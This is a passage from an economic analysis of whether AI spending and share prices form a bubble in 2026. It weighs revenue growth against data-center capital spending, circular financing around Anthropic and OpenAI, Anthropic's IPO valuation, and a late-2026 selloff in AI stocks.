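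If customers were spending about $225 billion a year in October 2026, spending would have to grow 29 percent a year to reach $650 billion by the end of 2030, which would be a sharp slowdown from 2026. Reaching $1.3 trillion would require growth of about 52 percent a year, and $2 trillion would require 69 percent. An industry that has been tripling could grow 50 or 60 percent a year, but it would have to keep that up for four years, and few industries of this size have done that.

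### Kedrosky and the railroads

Paul Kedrosky told Thompson in March that AI was still a bubble, and his argument started from how much companies were building. He ranks the build-out among the five largest in history, alongside canals, railroads, rural electrification and fiber optics. In each earlier case, he says, investors built more than was needed, the assets couldn't earn enough to repay the debt that financed them, and a series of crashes followed, though people later found uses for what was left.

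Railroads are his main example. They opened the western United States to settlement, but overbuilding left abandoned track and led to a series of financial crashes, starting in 1873. Many railroads and banks were destroyed, and many of the people who had invested in the railroads lost their money.

Kedrosky thinks developers, lenders and technology companies can each make reasonable decisions and together build more data centers than customers will pay for. A developer leasing to a hyperscaler sees a tenant with excellent credit, the lender sees that tenant's lease, and the hyperscaler sees a race that only a few competitors will survive. He also thinks this boom is unusual because it combines cheap credit, real estate, new technology and government support, each of which has caused major bubbles before.

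The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is also concerned that the race itself could lead companies to overspend, according to DSHR's Blog. Suppose three equally strong companies compete for a market that will earn the winner $90 billion. With a one-in-three chance of winning, each can justify spending $30 billion, which adds up to the entire prize. If each believes its chances are one in two, each can justify spending up to $45 billion, or $135 billion in total. In the bank's own model, competition can likewise push spending so high that the industry as a whole loses money.

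This is a good reason not to treat the hyperscalers' confidence as evidence of future demand. But AI doesn't look like a contest with one winner. Businesses often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Azhar expects many companies to keep sharing the market for computing capacity because customers can move their work between them. That flexibility also makes a data center less risky than a railroad. A second railroad between two small towns was useless if they needed only one, but a data center owner who loses OpenAI as a tenant can rent the same chips to someone else if total demand is high enough.

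In a study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, Gildea found about 200 booms that required large amounts of construction. Three in four ended in a bust, but about 50 did not, so Kedrosky overstates the case when he says that avoiding a bust would be a first in modern economic history. The count does depend on what qualifies as a boom or a bust. Warren and Gildea see two features that AI shares with the failed booms: investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. Unlike the earlier builders, AI companies have not so far built more than paying customers would use, but the railroads also seemed to have plenty of customers until too many new lines opened.

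### Perez's theory and Thompson's change of mind

Until early 2026, Thompson shared much of Kedrosky's view. He based it on the work of the economist Carlota Perez, whose book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes a pattern in which a major technology's success often begins with a bubble. Speculators invest heavily in a promising invention. Companies can't coordinate their construction or match it to future demand, so they build too much and the bubble bursts. After the crash, more patient investors take over, businesses learn to use the technology, and a long period of growth follows.

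According to the theory, spending runs ahead of revenue because companies can build a railroad or a data center in a few years, but their customers take longer to reorganize their work around it. This happens even when the technology eventually proves as useful as investors hoped. Thompson thought AI was following this pattern.

He changed his mind in March 2026 because customers adopted the new coding agents quickly and revenue rose fast as a result, which he would not have expected from Perez's theory. He concluded that AI might be a rare exception, with historic surges in revenue and spending arriving at the same time. He was still unsure enough to ask Kedrosky to talk him out of this view.

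Thompson was right to stop believing that revenue couldn't grow this fast. Revenue was growing faster than capital spending in percentage terms. Exponential View's figures imply that it was tripling each year in mid-2026, while the four largest spenders' capital expenditure was up 84 percent in the third quarter. In dollars, however, their quarterly capital expenditure rose by about $96 billion in a year, three times what customers spent in total on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026.

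If both growth rates continued, revenue would catch up with annual spending in a little under three years. By then, customers would be spending more than $4 trillion a year on AI, more than double even Bain's estimate of what the industry needs. Both are much more likely to slow down, and the result depends on which slows first. Tim Nyland of Synergy Asset Management told Burton that the growth rate of capital expenditure had already peaked in the third quarter. TrendForce also expects growth to slow, from 106 percent in 2026 to 60 percent in 2027. But 60 percent growth in 2027 would add more dollars than 106 percent growth in 2026, because it would start from a larger total.

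The surge is also consistent with Perez's theory. Strong early sales make companies more willing to build, and the four hyperscalers added at least about $80 billion to their 2026 plans after January. Unexpectedly fast revenue growth can lead to overbuilding if companies plan for it to continue. The evidence that changed Thompson's mind shows that demand could match the spending plans of early 2026, but the plans for 2027 are much bigger.

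### Is Anthropic's revenue circular?

All of this assumes that the revenue comes from people who want to use AI, not from companies trying to keep the boom going. Circular financing was a major worry in fall 2025, and Anthropic is an obvious company to check. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors. Amazon and Google also rent it compute, sell its models to their own customers and offer competing models. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting on Anthropic's draft prospectus, describes the two companies as investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors.

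The money Anthropic receives from Amazon and Google, which also invest in it, is mostly what other businesses pay for Claude on the two companies' cloud platforms. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calls Amazon and Google Anthropic's "largest revenue counterparties," which makes it sound as though they are buying Claude themselves. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of it.

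The four investors presumably also buy some Claude for their own use. Anthropic hasn't published how much, but Sacra puts the top five customers' combined share of revenue at 25 percent for the first nine months of 2026, so the four investors can't have supplied more than that. Their share is probably much smaller, since heavy users such as Meta are also likely to be among the largest customers. Even without that 25 percent, Anthropic's revenue for those nine months would be about $25 billion, far more than it forecast in fall 2025 for all of 2026.

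Money also flows from the investors to Anthropic and back to them as payment for compute. This makes the cloud companies' revenue look better, not Anthropic's. It was a serious problem in 2025, when Anthropic earned only 63 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, so at least 37 cents of each dollar had to come from investors or lenders. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid Anthropic about $1.77 for every dollar it spent on compute. That covered the compute bill, though Anthropic had other costs as well.

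New deals still mix investment with purchases. In April 2026 Amazon committed another $25 billion of equity to Anthropic, $5 billion of it upfront, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion, and the investment could cover less than a quarter of that. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

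Amazon and the other partners also have little formal power to make Anthropic buy from them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the company's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, which generally become ordinary voting shares when the partners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. But the partners have influence as suppliers because they decide how much scarce capacity to offer Anthropic, and the prospectus acknowledges that these relationships could create conflicts of interest.

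OpenAI is a clearer case of circular financing. Investors paid for more than half of its spending in the third quarter. Some of them, such as Nvidia and Amazon, sell the chips and computing capacity it needs. A data center that is full because OpenAI rents it with Amazon's or Nvidia's money is poor evidence of what customers will pay for.

### Where the customers' money comes from

Anthropic could also depend on investors indirectly, through its customers. InterCapital estimates that about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Some, like Uber and Meta, pay with revenue from outside the AI boom, such as Meta's advertising sales. Start-ups that sell products built on Claude may be paying with venture capital. DSHR's Blog quotes the economist Torsten Slok's figure that AI now accounts for 87 percent of venture funding, so if those investors lost enthusiasm, many start-ups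 would have less money for tokens.

Nobody has published a breakdown of Anthropic's revenue by the source of its customers' money. A start-up's spending on Anthropic is circular only to the extent that investors fund it. If Cursor collects $100 from an established software company and passes $60 to Anthropic, the $60 came from a real buyer. If Cursor collects only $50 and adds $10 from its investors to pay the same bill, only the $10 is circular.

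Lee's March argument would hold unless a very large share of the revenue were circular. Anthropic would miss its fall forecast only if more than 70 percent of its likely 2026 revenue vanished, and the evidence does not suggest that the circular share is anywhere near that. A much smaller share would still matter for the industry. If a fifth of the $225 billion that customers were spending in October came from AI investors, only $180 billion would be left to rely on in a downturn, and revenue would have to grow correspondingly more to pay for the data centers.

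DeLong raises a different doubt, which applies to profitable companies too. They may be buying AI because it already helps them or because they want to be ready for better models, and DeLong says nobody knows which. Spending on preparation is real demand, and it doesn't depend on investors. But companies will eventually want to see results from it, and they can cut an experimental budget more easily than a tool they use every day.

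### How Anthropic's shares raised its investors' profits

Anthropic's backers have benefited in their accounts as well as through sales. When a new funding round raises a private business's share price, a company that owns part of that business records the increase in the value of its stake as profit. If it bought the stake for $10 billion and new investors pay three times as much per share, it reports a $20 billion gain without selling anything. The rise in Anthropic's share price that produced huge accounting losses on its convertible notes also produced huge gains for its shareholders.

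These gains have been large enough to distort the profits of the world's biggest companies. One investor recorded about $50.5 billion of upward adjustments on its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to a filing quoted in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That is not far below the $62 billion of free cash flow that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together produced in the year to September. In the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains, not all of them from their stakes in Anthropic. Those gains raised the earnings of the whole S&P 500 by about 12 percent, according to the finance writer Baolian Wang, quoted on DSHR's Blog.

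An investor can't use a paper gain on Anthropic shares to pay a construction company or an electricity bill without selling the shares or borrowing against them. The gain also doesn't show that a data center is profitable, because it reflects what other investors think Anthropic is worth. Judging whether Amazon's AI business is paying for itself requires subtracting the gain from Amazon's profit and looking at what its cloud customers spend. If Anthropic's share price falls, the cloud companies will have to report losses under the same accounting rules, possibly just when they need to reassure their lenders.

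## What share prices say about a bubble

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the offering price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, more than 42 times its revenue over the previous four quarters. Two weeks later the shares cost almost 50 percent more, although Anthropic had published no new revenue figures. That autumn, many companies that supply chips and data centers to AI developers lost a large part of their value. These prices are relevant to the second kind of bubble, in which shares cost more than future profits justify.

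### Anthropic's falling multiple

Investors often value a company that makes little or no profit as a multiple of its annualized revenue. For most of 2026 Anthropic's multiple fell while its price rose.

| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 18 (share sale) | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
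| December 3 | $2.2 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |

The first two rows come from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Valuation Analysis* and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). The last row uses October's revenue, the latest available, and a share price of about $122 from ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). If revenue grew by 10 percent in November, the multiple in early December was about 25.

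The November value depends on which shares you count. In *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, Singh derives both totals from the prospectus, and the lower one would make the multiple only 12. But Sacra's figure of $1.5 trillion fits the later share price. A value of $2.2 trillion at $122 a share implies about 18 billion shares, which would have been worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83.

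From February to November, Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled and its annualized revenue rose almost sixfold, so its multiple of value to revenue fell. A multiple should fall as a company grows, because investors pay a high multiple for growth that hasn't happened yet. This makes the fall weaker evidence against a mania, in which you would expect prices to rise faster than revenue.

Suppose investors know that a company with $10 billion of revenue will grow to $100 billion and then be worth $500 billion. If you ignore interest, it is worth $500 billion today, or 50 times its revenue. Once revenue reaches $50 billion, the company is still worth $500 billion, which is 10 times its revenue. If investors pay $1 trillion at that point, the price has fallen from 50 times revenue to 20, but the shares cost twice what they are worth.

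Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by about 45 percent a month early in the year and by about 8 percent a month between July and October. The drop in the multiple from 27 to 19 is rather small for such a large slowdown. The multiple then returned to 27 in two weeks, and no published revenue figure explains why.

Anthropic's valuation multiple also depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. At $1.5 trillion, the company was worth 19 times its annualized revenue but about 327 times its 2025 revenue. For other giant share sales, R&D World uses full-year revenue and gets multiples of 4.8 for the oil company Saudi Aramco, 19.8 for the Chinese retailer Alibaba and 94.8 for SpaceX. Anthropic's full-year multiple is far higher, mostly because its revenue in 2025 was so much smaller than it is now.

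Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, found that only 14 of 4,110 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 were valued at more than 40 times their revenue over the previous 12 months (reported in Shao, 2026, *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side*). On average, those 14 did worse than the stock market afterward. That is a bad sign for people buying Anthropic's shares, but 14 companies is a small sample, and Anthropic's revenue was already running at an annual rate more than twice its total for the previous 12 months.

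### What the price requires

Ritter told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion requires a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit, which only a handful of companies have ever earned. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion at an annual rate, before tax.

In *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?*, the computer scientist Etzioni (2026) offers a quick way to estimate the company's value by multiplying its 2028 revenue by its profit margin and then by the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. According to Outlook Business, the valuation rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. With $200 billion of revenue, a 30 percent margin and a price of 25 times profit, Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion. At the third quarter's adjusted margin of 15 percent, the same value would require a price of 50 times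 profit.

A buyer also wants a return, so the company has to be worth more later than it is today. If buyers at $1.5 trillion want 10 percent a year for ten years, Anthropic has to be worth $3.9 trillion in 2036. If investors then pay 25 times profit, it needs $156 billion of profit after tax. At a profit of 20 cents per dollar of revenue, that takes about $780 billion of revenue, almost ten times October's annualized figure. The calculation assumes that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares. The table repeats it for other margins and for the price on December 3.

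| Profit after tax per dollar of revenue | Yearly growth needed at $1.5 trillion | Yearly growth needed at $2.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 34% | 40% |
| 20 cents | 25% | 30% |
| 30 cents | 20% | 25% |

All of these rates are far below Anthropic's growth in 2026, but the company would have to keep them up for a decade. Its current margin is closest to the one in the top row.

Aswath Damodaran's valuation falls near the middle row. By 董's account, he put Anthropic's fair value at $1.48 trillion before the share sale, assuming revenue of close to $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27 percent. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, is encouraged by how far the company's compute costs have fallen relative to revenue, but is less sure that customers will stay. Some had already moved to cheaper open-source models, and it is not yet known whether businesses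 would cut spending on agents in a recession.

The research firm New Constructs called Anthropic's share sale the "most ridiculous" of the year. In *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, Dina (2026) explains that the firm assumed Anthropic would keep 10 percent of revenue as after-tax operating profit. By the firm's calculation, justifying a price of $2 trillion would then require revenue to grow by 1,000 percent in 2026, double in 2027 and grow by 56 percent a year until 2035, when it would reach $3.6 trillion.

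Anthropic is on course to meet the first of these conditions, since 1,000 percent growth means about $50 billion of revenue in 2026. Given October's pace, it could quite possibly double that in 2027. The eight years of 56 percent growth are much less likely, though a margin above 10 percent would reduce the growth required.

In New Constructs' worst case, Anthropic is worth $144 billion. That is surprisingly low for a scenario in which the company makes $89 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035. At 15 times that profit, Anthropic would be worth about $1.3 trillion in 2035, or roughly $570 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. New Constructs is presumably subtracting very large investments made before then.

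Cape Fear Advisors calculated the ten-year return for an investor who buys Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming the company eventually grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. The investor would earn 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than a US government bond pays, if Anthropic's revenue in the coming year is $82 billion, and 11.4 to 13.9 percent if it is $193 billion. The $82 billion assumption now looks pessimistic, since Anthropic's annualized revenue had already reached $81 billion by the end of October.

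Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, thinks that exercises like these can't establish what such a young company is worth, because the assumptions matter far more than the mathematics. Damodaran's forecasts for 2036 revenue support this view, ranging from $200 billion in his worst case to $1.5 trillion in his best. With a 20 percent after-tax margin and the table's other assumptions, Anthropic would be worth about $390 billion today in the worst case and $2.9 trillion in the best. The November price is well inside that range, so nobody can show that it was irrational, but someone who paid it could still lose three-quarters of their money.

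Lenders are more cautious than shareholders because they get nothing extra if Anthropic reaches $1.5 trillion of revenue. Damodaran gives Anthropic's bond rating as BB+, one step below the investment grade that many pension funds and insurers require.

### The fall in software shares

Shares can also fall because AI works well. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in software companies because they feared AI agents would replace those companies' products.

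Many of these companies charge a yearly fee for each employee who uses their software. Agents threaten that business because a customer can have an agent write a replacement for the software, or use agents to do some employees' work and pay for fewer users.

Suppose a business pays a software company $500 a year for each of 1,000 users. It then spends $100,000 on tokens for an AI agent and needs the software for only 600 users. The software company loses $200,000 of revenue, the AI company gains $100,000, and the business saves $100,000. Total spending on technology falls from $500,000 to $400,000, even though AI revenue rises.

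This doesn't weaken Lee's argument about data centers, because the $100,000 can help pay for them no matter which company lost the sale. It matters more for share prices. Anthropic was still private in early 2026, so an ordinary index fund held the software companies that investors were selling, but held Anthropic only indirectly, through shareholders such as Amazon and Google. Adding Anthropic's expected profits to the stock market's total without subtracting the profits other companies will lose would make shares look cheaper than they are.

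The fall in prices reflected investors' fears and did not show that customers were canceling. Software companies are also heavy buyers of coding agents, so if AI hurt them badly enough, they would have less money to spend on Claude.

### The selloff of fall 2026

By late October, investors had started to worry about the opposite problem, that AI might never earn enough. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) found that Wall Street still expected AI to transform the economy but that investors were pulling back funding.

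The first big drop came after the midterm elections on November 3, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Burton reports that on November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was down 5.4 percent in afternoon trading, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had its worst day since April 2025. Investors feared that governments would restrict data center construction. Share prices recovered some of the losses the next day, but the columnist Martin (2026), in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, saw the "hallmarks of an unsustainable party."

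On November 18, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share. Large investors had urged a low price, and this one valued the company at the bottom of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range it had reportedly sought. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, the shares opened the next day at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed just above $97, up 17 percent, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

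Investors had hoped the sale would lift the whole market, but on November 20 the market fell sharply. Anthropic lost more than 8 percent, and the S&P 500 entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent high. The Nasdaq lost 10 percent over the week, its worst since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The following week, Anthropic's shares briefly traded below $83.

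Prices then recovered somewhat, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026)). On December 1 the S&P 500 reached 7,404, and AI shares were still recovering (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)).

AI shares fell again on December 4, after the report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* and The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) give the closing prices for several of the companies involved:

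| Company | Business | Change on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI chips | −12.2% |
| Oracle | Builds data centers for OpenAI | −9.5% |
| AMD | Designs chips | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | Designs chips | −7.8% |
| Anthropic | Develops AI models | +4.1% |

Oracle's shares were at their lowest in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187, both almost unchanged from a week earlier. More S&P 500 shares rose than fell that day. Anthropic closed at a record, with a value well above $2 trillion, according to the news agency APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026).

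### Why prices fell

Analysts named several causes, and only some of them have to do with whether customers will pay for AI.

Interest rates also affect AI share prices. In September the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time in more than three years, and in early December traders put the chance of another increase that month at about 95 percent. Higher rates make borrowing for data centers more expensive and reduce what distant profits are worth today. If investors want 10 percent a year instead of 9, a profit due in ten years is worth about 9 percent less now, even if the company's prospects haven't changed. AI shares are especially sensitive to this because buyers pay mostly for profits they expect in the 2030s.

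The elections changed expectations about construction more than expectations about demand. If governments restrict new data centers, Nvidia will sell fewer chips, but the owners of existing data centers may be able to charge more, since less capacity will be available to rent. Restrictions would also make overbuilding less likely. The early November news therefore lowered share prices while somewhat reducing the risk of the other kind of bubble.

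Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November amid questions about personal conduct and national security, and returned less than two weeks later. On December 3, senators questioned him about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The next day, a journalist reported that the company would file its quarterly report late. Some of that day's 7.8 percent drop surely came from this news rather than OpenAI's.

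OpenAI's flat revenue is the cause most directly related to demand. Technology analyst Luke Lango told Kiplinger that it challenged the belief that demand for AI is growing exponentially. But because Anthropic was still growing, he thought customers were probably moving to other suppliers. The rise in Anthropic's shares fits that explanation. So does the fall in Oracle's, because OpenAI is by far Oracle's most important data center customer.

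The fall in chipmakers' shares is harder to explain by customers switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. Somebody would still need the chips, and Broadcom has large contracts connected to both companies. Investors may have concluded that total spending would grow more slowly, or that OpenAI would have trouble paying for what it had ordered. OpenAI could have that trouble even if demand for AI were strong, if the customers went to other companies.

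Part of the movement had little to do with news. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley told Reuters that many short-term investors had sold technology shares they had bought with borrowed money, and might now have to buy back in. A trader quoted by APA attributed part of the recovery to investors closing bets that prices would fall.

### Two readings of the selloff

The economist Baker (2026) wrote in *The AI Bubble* on November 23 that the bubble was deflating. He welcomed this because he thinks bubbles do more damage the longer they last. By his figures, Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value since its October peak, and its shares were down 33 percent for the year. CoreWeave's were down 45 percent and Oracle's 48 percent. Oracle's bond yields were typical of companies that might default, which made it harder for the company to keep building.

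Baker had long predicted a crash, so his verdict isn't surprising, but losses this large are hard to dismiss as an ordinary bad month. They still don't meet Azhar and Warren's test for a bubble, which requires share values to fall by half and stay down for years, and investment to halve as well. Oracle comes close to meeting the first condition, but the largest spenders were still expanding their construction plans in October.

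The other reading is that investors became more cautious while the businesses kept improving. If a share falls from $100 to $80 while the company's expected yearly profit per share rises from $4 to $5, its price drops from 25 times profit to 16. A bubble in prices can shrink this way without the industry collapsing. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) observed on December 4 that companies' profits were generally doing well, though its examples were a cosmetics retailer and a grocer.

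Rising profits are weaker evidence against a bubble if AI spending produces them. Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?* suggests that circular financing and aggressive accounting may be distorting earnings. Ordinary accounting can also distort them. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of chips that cost the chipmaker $20 billion to produce. The chipmaker reports $40 billion of profit right away, while the hyperscaler spreads its cost over six years and records only $10 billion in the first. Their combined profit that year rises by $30 billion before any customer has paid to use the chips. If no customer ever pays, the two companies will have lost a combined $20 billion by the end of the sixth year.

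Expected profits can therefore rise through most of a construction boom, even one that ends badly. A low price relative to profit may only mean that investors doubt the profit will last. Tim Nyland told Burton that a market crash would require capital expenditure to stop completely, which he did not expect. That seems too confident about chipmakers' shares. If hyperscalers buy the same number of chips next year as this year, Nvidia's sales stop growing, and its shares can drop a long way if investors have paid for growth.

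Anthropic's rising share price is the best evidence that investors haven't given up on AI as a whole, but only a small part of the company is being traded. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, roughly 5 percent of the total, and employees and early investors usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell theirs. Stan reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, which plans to go public in 2027, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If Altman is right, part of Anthropic's price reflects scarcity, and the price could fall as more shares become available even if revenue keeps growing.
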